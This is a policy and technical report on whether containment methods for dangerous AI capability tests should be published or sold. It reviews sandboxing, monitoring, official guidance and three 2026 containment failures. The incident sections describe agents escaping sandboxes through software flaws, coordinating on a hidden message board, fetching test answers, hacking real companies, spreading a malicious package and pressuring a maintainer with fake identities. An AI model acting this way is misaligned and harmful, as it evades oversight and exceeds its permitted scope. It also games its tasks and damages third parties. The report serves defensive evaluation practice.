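# Should techniques for safely containing dangerous AI evaluations be shared openly or sold?

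## What is there to share or sell?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside testers include government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-profit organisations such as METR, and private firms. Containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. Containment failed at several organisations in 2026, which made it urgent to decide who should know how to build it. Those who know how can publish that knowledge, share it with a restricted group, charge for it or keep it to themselves.

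### Why the test itself is risky

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a conventional program, which a person must change and rerun after it fails a test, an agent can change its approach during the test. Lu explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) that an agent whose first attempt fails can plan again, use another tool, delegate work to a second agent or write new code. The test usually fixes the goal but not the method, so repeated attempts push the agent towards any route that works. If the intended route is blocked, one through the real internet may work just as well.

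Testers also lower the model's safeguards on purpose, because they learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses every request to do so. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute had turned off the developers' misuse filters and left the internet open, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Some models are tested before they are finished, and OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A realistic practice network gives better evidence about how the model would act on real networks, but its working tools and live connections also give the agent the means to do real damage. Nobody knows beforehand how capable the model is, since the test is meant to find that out.

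### A small evaluator prepares a hacking test

Suppose a firm of six people wins a contract to test whether a new model can break into a company's network unaided. The firm builds a practice network out of virtual machines (computers simulated in software), plants weaknesses in them, puts a file on the last machine and tells the model to fetch it. The model runs on its developer's computers, but the commands it issues run on the firm's.

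Those commands need to run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they cannot touch the firm's own files. In Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, the evaluation program stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, as *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. The firm still has to decide how strong the isolation should be. An ordinary container, a common and light form of sandbox, shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, and code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a page of the public manual for its evaluation platform Hawk, describes hardened settings that add a boundary between the agent and that kernel. These settings can be slow. In one of METR's measurements, a loop that starts one program after another managed about 35 starts a second on a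 locked-down virtual machine, compared with about 410 on a more open setting, because each start had to wait for the system to record it.

The firm must next control the network. METR's sandboxes have no internet access by default, and whoever sets up the test must grant any that the agent needs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* also explains how the platform keeps the credentials for calling the model out of the agent's reach. A firm can copy a sound design like this and still leave a barrier open through a wrong setting, which is called a misconfiguration. For example, when Inspect generates the settings for a sandbox in Docker, a popular container program, it turns the network off. If a user supplies a settings file, that file replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that turns off the network, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. AISI's *Sandboxing*,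 the relevant page of the Inspect documentation, tells users to put the line back. Lu proposes checking the barrier independently by sending a test connection, then examining a separately collected network record to see whether the connection was stopped.

Some developers offer web search or code execution tools that run on their own servers, where the firm's network rules do not apply. METR advises evaluators to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends granting few permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

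METR's manual warns that "isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does," so the firm also needs monitoring. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring is meant to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and to trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. Lu would send the findings to the evaluators but never to the agent, which could use them to learn what the evaluators are watching for. Monitoring is a running cost, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI is a large developer with several layers of detectors, so six people testing one model might need less, but they would still have to pay for some monitoring.

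Operators also need a way to stop the agent. Ending its own process may not stop its work, because it may have delegated tasks, scheduled others for later or launched a program that runs independently. Lu therefore asks for a protected record of everything the agent starts, which the shutdown system can use to cancel tasks and revoke access. Even a perfect shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system or retrieve information that has already left. The Australian guidance tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures, which seems wise.

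Somebody has to know when to stop a run. Lu would do so if the outer barrier comes under threat, the run reaches an agreed limit, or the evaluators lose adequate monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The firm of six could adopt that rule immediately and for free, but would have more trouble keeping someone awake overnight to apply it.

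### Five kinds of containment knowledge

The firm needs five kinds of knowledge, which differ a good deal in how useful they are to other evaluators and how dangerous they would be if misused.

Guidance is general advice on what to do, such as the Australian publication. Designs and code are plans and software that others can use to build an environment, such as METR's platform and its manual, or the sandboxing plug-ins that AISI has released. Live configuration means the exact settings, addresses, credentials and monitoring rules of an environment in use. For example, anyone can read in METR's manual that a sandbox may run at a "standard" or a "strict" level and that each operator chooses the default, but the default that a particular operator has chosen, and the machines and alarms it uses, are part of that operator's live configuration.

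Many known but unfixed flaws come to light through red-teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own system, or has others attack it, to find weaknesses. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had used its strongest models to red-team its containment. Until a flaw is fixed, knowing about it is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. A description of the flaw is far safer to pass on after the fix, provided that other organisations running the same software have fixed it too.

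Incident records are accounts of what went wrong, including near misses, which did no harm but exposed a weakness that could have. One example is AISI's report on its July 2026 test, which set out which of the institute's own choices had contributed to the failure and what it planned to change. Two months later, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the changes AISI had made to internet access, live monitoring and test design. This paper is close to guidance, since AISI hoped it would help others who do similar work.

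Running an environment is different from knowing how to build one. The firm could read every public manual and still prefer to pay a company to supply the machines, install the security updates and answer the alarms. That company can sell this service without having a secret method. PyPI's *Inspect Sandboxes* page, in the public catalogue of Python software, offers a free package that connects Inspect to sandboxes at two cloud companies, Daytona and Modal, but using it requires an account with one of them. Lu hopes that organisations with few resources will share evaluation infrastructure and the evidence of how well its controls have worked. Lu leaves it to future research to find ways of telling which of that evidence still holds in a new setting. Until then, a firm that rents an environment has to do some checking of its own.

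### From open publication to secrecy

Open publication lets anyone read and copy the material. Sharing within a restricted group gives it only to members, who accept limits on passing it on. A licence permits a user to run or adapt a design on stated terms, with or without a fee. A paid service sells use of an environment and may reveal little of how it works. Secrecy keeps everything inside the organisation that produced it.

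An organisation can choose different options from these for different things it knows, and the firm of six would probably encounter them all in a single week. It could take guidance from the Australian government's website and code from AISI, rent sandboxes from a cloud company, license a monitoring program, and hear about a newly discovered flaw from a closed group of evaluators. It would keep its own addresses and passwords secret.

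*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also makes a case for deciding piece by piece, in the context of states that distrust one another. It argues that sharing evaluation methods may advance a rival's capabilities by giving the rival a clear measure of progress or revealing how to get the most out of a model. Sharing evaluation infrastructure, it suggests, would probably not carry the same risks. This distinction is useful but too coarse for containment. A general sandbox design and a list of a sandbox's unfixed vulnerabilities are both knowledge about infrastructure, but hardly anyone would treat them alike.

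### Public, club and private goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can practically be kept from using it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines a good as non-excludable if keeping people out is prohibitively costly or impractical. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A club good, such as a subscription database, is excludable but non-rival. A private good, such as an hour of an engineer's time, is both.

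| | What one more user takes from the others | Can the holder keep outsiders out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Nothing | Not after publication | Public, once published |
| Designs and code | Nothing | Yes, until publication | Club, then public |
| Live configuration | Security, if the user is hostile or careless | Yes | Closest to private |
| Known unfixed flaws | Nothing, while every user is a defender | Yes, though leaks are likelier in a large group | Club, until the repair |
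| Incident records | Nothing | Yes, until publication | Club, then public |
| Running an environment | Machine time and staff hours | Yes | Private |

Live configuration does not fit the scheme well. Reading it does not use it up, but in practice it behaves like a private good, because the firm's list of alarm rules protects the firm only while few people know it and would be of little help to an evaluator with different machines. Guidance, designs and incident records can be club goods or public goods, depending mostly on what the holder decides. A holder who has sold a design for years can still publish it, but cannot recall it once others have copied it.

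People who favour openness often call such knowledge a commons. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, treated information as a common-pool resource, the economists' term for things like fisheries and pastures, which are hard to fence off and which users can exhaust. The comparison holds only loosely, because any number of evaluators can follow the same sandbox design without wearing it out. Levine, writing on knowledge as a commons, quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that whoever receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine", and Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, insists that knowledge commons and physical commons are fundamentally unlike.

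The danger with containment knowledge is that too few people produce and maintain it. Because others can copy an idea, private firms invest less in ideas than society would want. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI developers to release small versions of their models, applies it to AI safety. The shortage is visible in evaluation. When AISI released the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its own systems, it observed that much of the work behind a serious evaluation is "rarely documented" and that every team develops it from scratch.

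Containment techniques also need upkeep. AISI calls the Playbook a snapshot and promises to keep updating it. Inspect checks that Docker has the features it needs but does not check for security updates. According to the Inspect documentation, users are responsible for installing those updates, both on Docker and on the computer that runs it. If the firm of six builds its sandbox from an excellent free design in January and never updates it, by summer it may be testing a stronger model in a sandbox with publicly known vulnerabilities.

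## What did the containment failures of 2026 show about bought and published methods?

Three sets of containment failures became public in the summer of 2026, each under a different arrangement. In the first, OpenAI was testing its own models in an environment it built and ran itself. In the second, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had hired a commercial vendor, Irregular, to run hacking tests. In the third, AISI, which gives away much of its evaluation software, was running its own hacking test. OpenAI's models were involved in all three.

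### OpenAI tests its own models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack software, and OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models had no direct internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in a program inside the test environment, reached the internet through it and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

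The flawed program came from an outside company, and OpenAI hosted it internally so that models could install the software packages they needed. So even an in-house environment contained a bought component, and the supplier's other customers presumably had the same flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to the supplier, which could then prepare a fix for everyone.

Other weaknesses were more ordinary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces the trouble to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before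 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared program. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed. OpenAI writes that the people leading that response were not aware of the message board or its significance.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company later concluded that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had this method, so it did not need to buy it or wait for someone to publish it.

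### One vendor, four customers

Irregular is a Tel Aviv-based security-testing company that AI developers hire to assess how dangerous a model is before release. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*. Irregular's postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes a typical job as at least thousands of simulated attacks, usually completed in about 48 to 72 hours.

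The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models' instructions described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. In one exercise, the name Irregular had invented for the target company also belonged to a real website, which some models attacked.

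Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four runs of that exercise ended inside the real company's systems, where the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a different exercise, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so it was available. In another, a model that could not reach its practice target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed anything until late July.

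After one of its models exploited a weakness in another company's service, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving the model internet access (The Star, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May during tests by Irregular. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

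The four customers learned of the problem by different routes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that all four sets of breaches belonged to one issue and said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic, however, found the incidents in its own records and told Irregular. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI that a misconfiguration had let its models onto the internet, and that a model had exploited a real website and found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular also told OpenAI that the same testing environment had produced related incidents at other developers.

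| Customer | How it learned | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found the incidents itself on 23 and 24 July; told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September |

Once Irregular knew, it passed the news on quickly, and it knew whom to call. This is an advantage of a paid service, because a vendor has a list of its customers, whereas the publisher of a free tool may not know who uses it.

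Buying the tests also created a weakness that an in-house team is less likely to have, because each company's engineers could assume that the other's had checked the internet connection. Anthropic wrote the instructions telling its models they had no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It lists checks that either could have made, including testing every route to the internet before starting and watching the logs as the tests ran.

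Hiring a vendor also did little to shift responsibility. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to the company's chief executive and questioned Meta's own sandboxing, monitoring and rules for lowering safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A customer that takes this approach needs to understand containment well enough to inspect what it is buying, and it can't do that if the vendor keeps all of its methods secret.

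### A public institute and its own advice

AISI's test compared a new practice network with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

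AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access this time. The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's internal systems, and AISI saw no agent try to break out of them. The incident is therefore not evidence against AISI's sandbox designs, published or otherwise. AISI misjudged how much freedom to allow the agents outside the sandbox. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

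AISI's own sandboxing guidelines recommend configuring the sandbox to suit each evaluation, and AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. An organisation can evidently publish good advice on containment and still fail to follow it. AISI also had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation itself. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. By then, some of the activity was three days old.

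Faulty tasks also contributed. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. OpenAI found a similar problem in ExploitGym. Before the incident, its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI now plans extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route, and OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The lesson is more credible because two organisations with quite different environments ran into the same problem. Other evaluators could adopt AISI's check with little effort, and an attacker would gain nothing from reading about it.

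### Would more knowledge have helped?

Publishing or selling containment methods can prevent only accidents caused by a lack of those methods. Outside experts disagreed about whether that was the cause of the 2026 failures. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought that an evaluator could follow every existing best practice and still need new ones.

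Mittelsteadt is more persuasive about Irregular's tests. Irregular itself believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents, although it doubts this will remain true as models become stronger. Fredrikson's view fits OpenAI's case better, because no handbook could have listed flaws that nobody had yet reported. But even in that case, monitoring that OpenAI already had would have given warning in time.

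Access to more designs, free or paid, would therefore probably have changed little at these organisations, because they all employed specialists and could have written most of the available guidance themselves. But the incidents of 2026 happened to experts, so they are weak evidence of what beginners need. Guidance could still help the firm of six in the earlier example, which may not know that an invented company name can turn out to be real.

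### How a fault spreads through copies

Constantin argues that the failures show a problem with managing a supplier rather than what models can do, because they came from one misconfigured environment and not from four companies independently losing control of four models. This is mostly right. The companies competed with one another and had developed their models separately, but they depended on the same machines and assumptions for these tests, so hiring a vendor that a rival already used did not give a developer a second safeguard.

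A free toolkit can create the same dependence without any contract. Suppose a popular evaluation package came with an example settings file that left the network open. Teams would copy the file and change only the parts they cared about, so even teams that had never spoken to each other would all be running evaluations with the network open. Inspect's handling of Docker settings files shows how easily an ordinary change could cause this.

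Vendors and free toolkits differ more in how people find and repair faults. Anyone can read a public settings file, so a stranger may spot an error before it does harm. Irregular's customers could not easily inspect its machines, and the fault lasted from April to July. But Irregular could disable the affected evaluation for everyone at once, while the maintainers of a public toolkit can only release a correction and hope that people install it.

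Publishing Irregular's designs might not have exposed this fault, because it lay partly in the live configuration and partly in what each company believed about that configuration. Someone had to test the connection on the actual machines. A vendor's own staff can do that, as can a customer or independent inspector whom the vendor lets in, without publishing the configuration.

### One disclosure leads to another

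News of the incidents spread much faster than any containment method could have. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its past evaluations for runs in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to break-ins. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity.

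By 29 July, eight days after announcing one incident, OpenAI had learned from Irregular that its models had caused another. Without OpenAI's public report, Anthropic might not have searched its records for some time, and OpenAI might have kept buying tests run in an environment with the same fault.

OpenAI's initial report included very little about how to build better containment. It gave only preliminary findings, and the fuller account was still five weeks away. But Anthropic needed to know only that a model had reached the internet during a supposedly isolated test and that this was worth looking for. A short incident record can therefore be useful long before the investigation ends, even while the flaws behind the incident remain confidential.

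Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued in a statement published by OpenAI that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models and data, so he had reason to favour that view before the attack. The events support him on the value of reporting incidents, but they give little evidence about whether companies should publish their designs. Some of the reporting was also private, as Irregular alerted its customers through private messages.

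By keeping its incidents private, Google left other evaluators and the public with the wrong count of affected developers. Google had known about the incidents since the end of July and thought they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The delay probably did not prolong the danger, because Irregular says it had fixed the fault before any of the public statements about its tests.

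### Three public accounts compared

OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all published an explanation, and other evaluators could learn far more from two of them than from the third.

| | OpenAI, on the Hugging Face case | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | One large intrusion, plus accounts on four other services | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | No total; fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
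| Dates of the activity | A timeline from 12 May to 19 July | 25 to 28 July | None |
| Main causes | Unknown software flaws, missing monitoring, slow escalation, models' misconduct | Open internet, difficult or faulty tasks, no live monitoring, unclear limits | Unintended internet access, a fictional name that matched a real site |
| Main remedies | Stronger isolation, compulsory monitoring, clearer power to stop a run | Tighter internet controls, live monitoring, better test design | More manual review, a team to challenge assumptions, repeated checks of names and set-up |
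| Outside review | The security firm CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | METR review planned | None named |

AISI published its account one week after detecting the activity. The accompanying technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons notes is 35 pages long, describes five factors that may have contributed. AISI paused its highest-risk tests. On 1 October, it reported that it had resumed most evaluation work after making the changes it had promised.

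OpenAI's account took longer and changed over time. The July announcement described a highly isolated environment and did not mention that staff had seen warning signs in May, which the August report did mention. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as the August report, so readers could compare the two. Early reports are useful as warnings, but anyone who wants to redesign an environment should probably wait for the later ones.

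### Irregular's explanation and its critics

In its August postmortem, Irregular said that the customers' disclosures all referred to "the same underlying issue", not materially separate incidents. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company name is not in use before choosing it, but this time the check missed a little-known website. Irregular said that incidents were very rare and usually came hundreds of steps into a run. It also argued that most leading models could easily have exploited the website because it lacked common protections.

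Irregular added that such tests are hard to monitor because nearly everything a model does in a hacking exercise looks like an attack. An ordinary alarm would go off constantly. This is a fair point about judging a model's intentions, but a weaker excuse for missing the internet access. In a test that is supposed to be isolated, any successful connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble, whatever the model intended.

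Security specialists were unimpressed by Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that several incidents with one root cause are still several incidents. He also noticed that Irregular gave different explanations for the clash of names. It blamed human oversight, but also stressed the site's obscurity and warned that new sites can appear after a test is designed. Checking names again before each run would mainly help with new sites. Woodward concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" because it gave no dates for the corrections and no standard for judging them.

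Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that monitoring seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service. The Record itself pointed out that Irregular called manual review insufficient but proposed more of it as a principal remedy. Those positions are compatible if Irregular also improves its automatic tools, as it says it is doing. The postmortem states that Irregular made sure the affected third parties were notified, although The Record wrote that Irregular had not said whether they had been.

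Anthropic's report raises a more serious difficulty. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario, and the clash of names can explain only one of them. All three involved an open internet connection. How that connection came to be open matters more to other evaluators than the clash of names, but Irregular's postmortem explains it in much less detail.

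Irregular said it had waited to publish the post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Google was also a customer but did not comment publicly until September, so Irregular may have meant only the customers that had chosen to speak. Either way, a vendor's duty to its customers influenced when everyone else could learn from its mistake. Customers may reasonably want such discretion, and a vendor that didn't provide it might lose their business.

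Irregular promised to make up for some of this with an open white paper on best practices, which it said would discuss standards for internet access during pre-release tests. OpenAI said it expected to take part. Irregular gave no publication date, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of the paper. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. If the paper appears, Irregular will be giving away guidance while still charging to run the tests.

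### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

After the first two announcements, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that "two lab disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern". More disclosures followed, but the number of independent cases grew less than the headlines suggested. Irregular's four customers count as one case because they used the same vendor. OpenAI's in-house test and AISI's bring the total to three independent cases.

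The incident rates reported by Anthropic and AISI do not show whether bought environments are safer than those of a public institute. Anthropic found incidents in about 1 of every 23,500 runs and AISI in about 1 of every 12, but they counted different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action outside the agreed limits, including opening accounts with outside services. AISI had also deliberately turned on the internet and was using tasks that proved unusually likely to provoke such actions. It is also unclear whether Irregular's environment was riskier than Anthropic's other ones, because Anthropic's total does not show how many of the 141,006 runs used Irregular's machines.

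Reporting was also selective. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse, when Google had already known of its own for weeks. Organisations that never searched their records would have had nothing to report. An evaluator with poor logs could look safer than Anthropic, which found its incidents because it had kept and read the transcripts.

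Neither bought nor published methods had a comparison group. None of the three cases involved a small team that had downloaded a published environment and run a dangerous model in it. Such teams may have avoided accidents, or may have had some without noticing. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would need to know how many tests each evaluator ran, where its environment came from and whether that environment had internet access, including for evaluators that found no incidents.

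## How much is already public, and what is held back?

A small team could start building a containment environment today from published material. Governments and evaluators have released plenty of general guidance and software. They withhold the settings of environments in use and the flaws they have not yet fixed. It is less clear how much is withheld about the largest developers' environments, which the companies describe mostly in outline, and about near misses.

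### The software AISI gives away

AISI released the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit in August 2025, a little over a year after Inspect. AISI had found existing sandboxes too limited for testing agents. Some could run a program safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet, which many evaluation tasks require. The toolkit consists of three plug-ins for Inspect and a written protocol that helps users decide how much isolation they need.

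The simplest plug-in uses Docker Compose, which runs a group of containers together, and suits a team setting up its first agent test. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across many computers. This plug-in can imitate a more complex network, and it starts and stops containers as needed. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers a plug-in for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, because these isolate an agent more strongly than containers do.

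The protocol divides isolation into three types. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the computer that the sandbox runs on. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach, including the internet. A model that only answers written questions has no tools and needs little isolation of any type. The firm of six has to let the model run code because it wants to know whether the model can break into a practice network. It therefore gives up most tooling isolation and depends heavily on host and network isolation.

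AISI's July 2026 test showed that strong isolation on one axis does not make up for an opening on another, so an evaluator has to decide about each axis separately. AISI expects the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the risk to make these decisions together for each evaluation, though in a six-person firm one person may hold both roles.

AISI uses every part of the toolkit and has helped METR, Apollo Research (a safety organisation) and CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre) adopt the plug-ins. Apollo gave up its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. According to AISI, Apollo said that Inspect had features, including secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its cloud platform on Inspect and published that platform too. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code.

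This is good evidence that specialists can build on published containment code, but weaker evidence that beginners can, since all three organisations had AISI's help and already tested AI systems professionally.

The toolkit's original announcement is also dated. In 2025 AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it described defences against a model that deliberately attacks its sandbox as ongoing research. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws in a program inside their own test environment. Anyone adopting the toolkit now should choose a level of isolation to suit current models.

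### A plan for the whole platform

A sandbox is only one part of an evaluation platform. In June 2026 AISI published the Engineering Playbook, which divides the platform into five layers. Evaluate is the framework for writing and scoring tests. Isolate covers sandboxing and how to match containment to the risk of the work. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit those calls and control their cost. Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power. Scale uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

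AISI suggests that other organisations could use the five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", or take a single component. It describes the release as parts of its research stack and links to code only "where it exists", so for some components readers get an explanation and have to write the software themselves. Isolate is the easiest part for the firm of six to adopt, because the sandboxing toolkit already supplies code for it. AISI spent two years building its platform. The Playbook can save a newcomer much of the design work, but the newcomer still has to do all the work of keeping the machines running.

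Companies publish designs too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to contain agents in ordinary use: a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, a sandbox on the user's computer, and a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic has released the code for the sandbox used by its coding agent, Claude Code, so that outsiders can inspect it. The sandbox blocks network access by default and lets the agent write only inside its workspace.

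Evaluators cannot simply copy these designs, because Anthropic made them for products whose safeguards are switched on, but they can learn from how the designs failed. The established isolation software Anthropic used proved dependable, while Anthropic had itself written the component behind its most consequential incident. A small evaluator should probably assemble well-known parts and write as little new security software as it can. CrowdStrike, the security firm that reviewed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, offers another free design in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. It has seven layers, arranged so that if one fails or is misconfigured, the others catch the problem.

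### Official guidance

Four pieces of official guidance appeared between July and November 2026, and some are much more useful to a builder than others.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* gives the most direct technical advice. Three US agencies issued it jointly in October 2026: NIST, which sets standards, NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means that recipients may share it without restriction. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how far security information may be passed on. The agencies could have chosen a more restrictive label, so they evidently thought that advice at this level would help defenders more than attackers.

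The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under technical controls, the agencies advise operators to allow only approved network connections where possible and to route any traffic a test requires through a monitored gateway. They also recommend single-use machines and a way to cut off an agent quickly.

Much of this seems to respond to the summer's failures. The agencies want operators to restrict agents to their intended channels, which would rule out a message board like the one at OpenAI. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also ask for instructions that state the limits of the task, which were unclear in AISI's test.

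The six-person firm could turn these controls into a checklist in an afternoon and check its environment against most of the items. It could not build the environment from them, because an engineer would learn that traffic should go through a gateway but not which program to use or how to configure it. Most items carry a reference code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, which will help firms that already use it. The agencies also leave some problems for later, such as how to score the severity of an incident.

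*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November, comes closest to the firm's situation. It covers tests of hacking ability in which an agent has tools, credentials or network access, or in which the testers have reduced the model's safeguards. The directorate wrote it primarily for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, but includes small and medium businesses in the audience. It advises these leaders to have someone work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The mistaken instructions in Irregular's tests for Anthropic show the danger of relying on prompts. The head of a small firm could use the main recommendations to decide whether a test should go ahead, but the firm's engineer would still need something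 like AISI's protocol to set up the sandbox.

AISI addressed its own proposals of 12 October to leading developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices and controls that AISI thinks these companies most urgently need, partly because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. AISI presents the proposals as a starting point for work with industry, although Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described them as technical guidance. AISI does not want to make them compulsory, and hopes the resulting practice could later inform formal technical standards. The Playbook is therefore more useful to an evaluator who has a test to run next month.

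The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a detailed guide for outside evaluators, with advice on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping records, but it has very little on containment. The network excluded tests of agents from the guide and referred readers to other publications for questions such as how to configure a sandbox.

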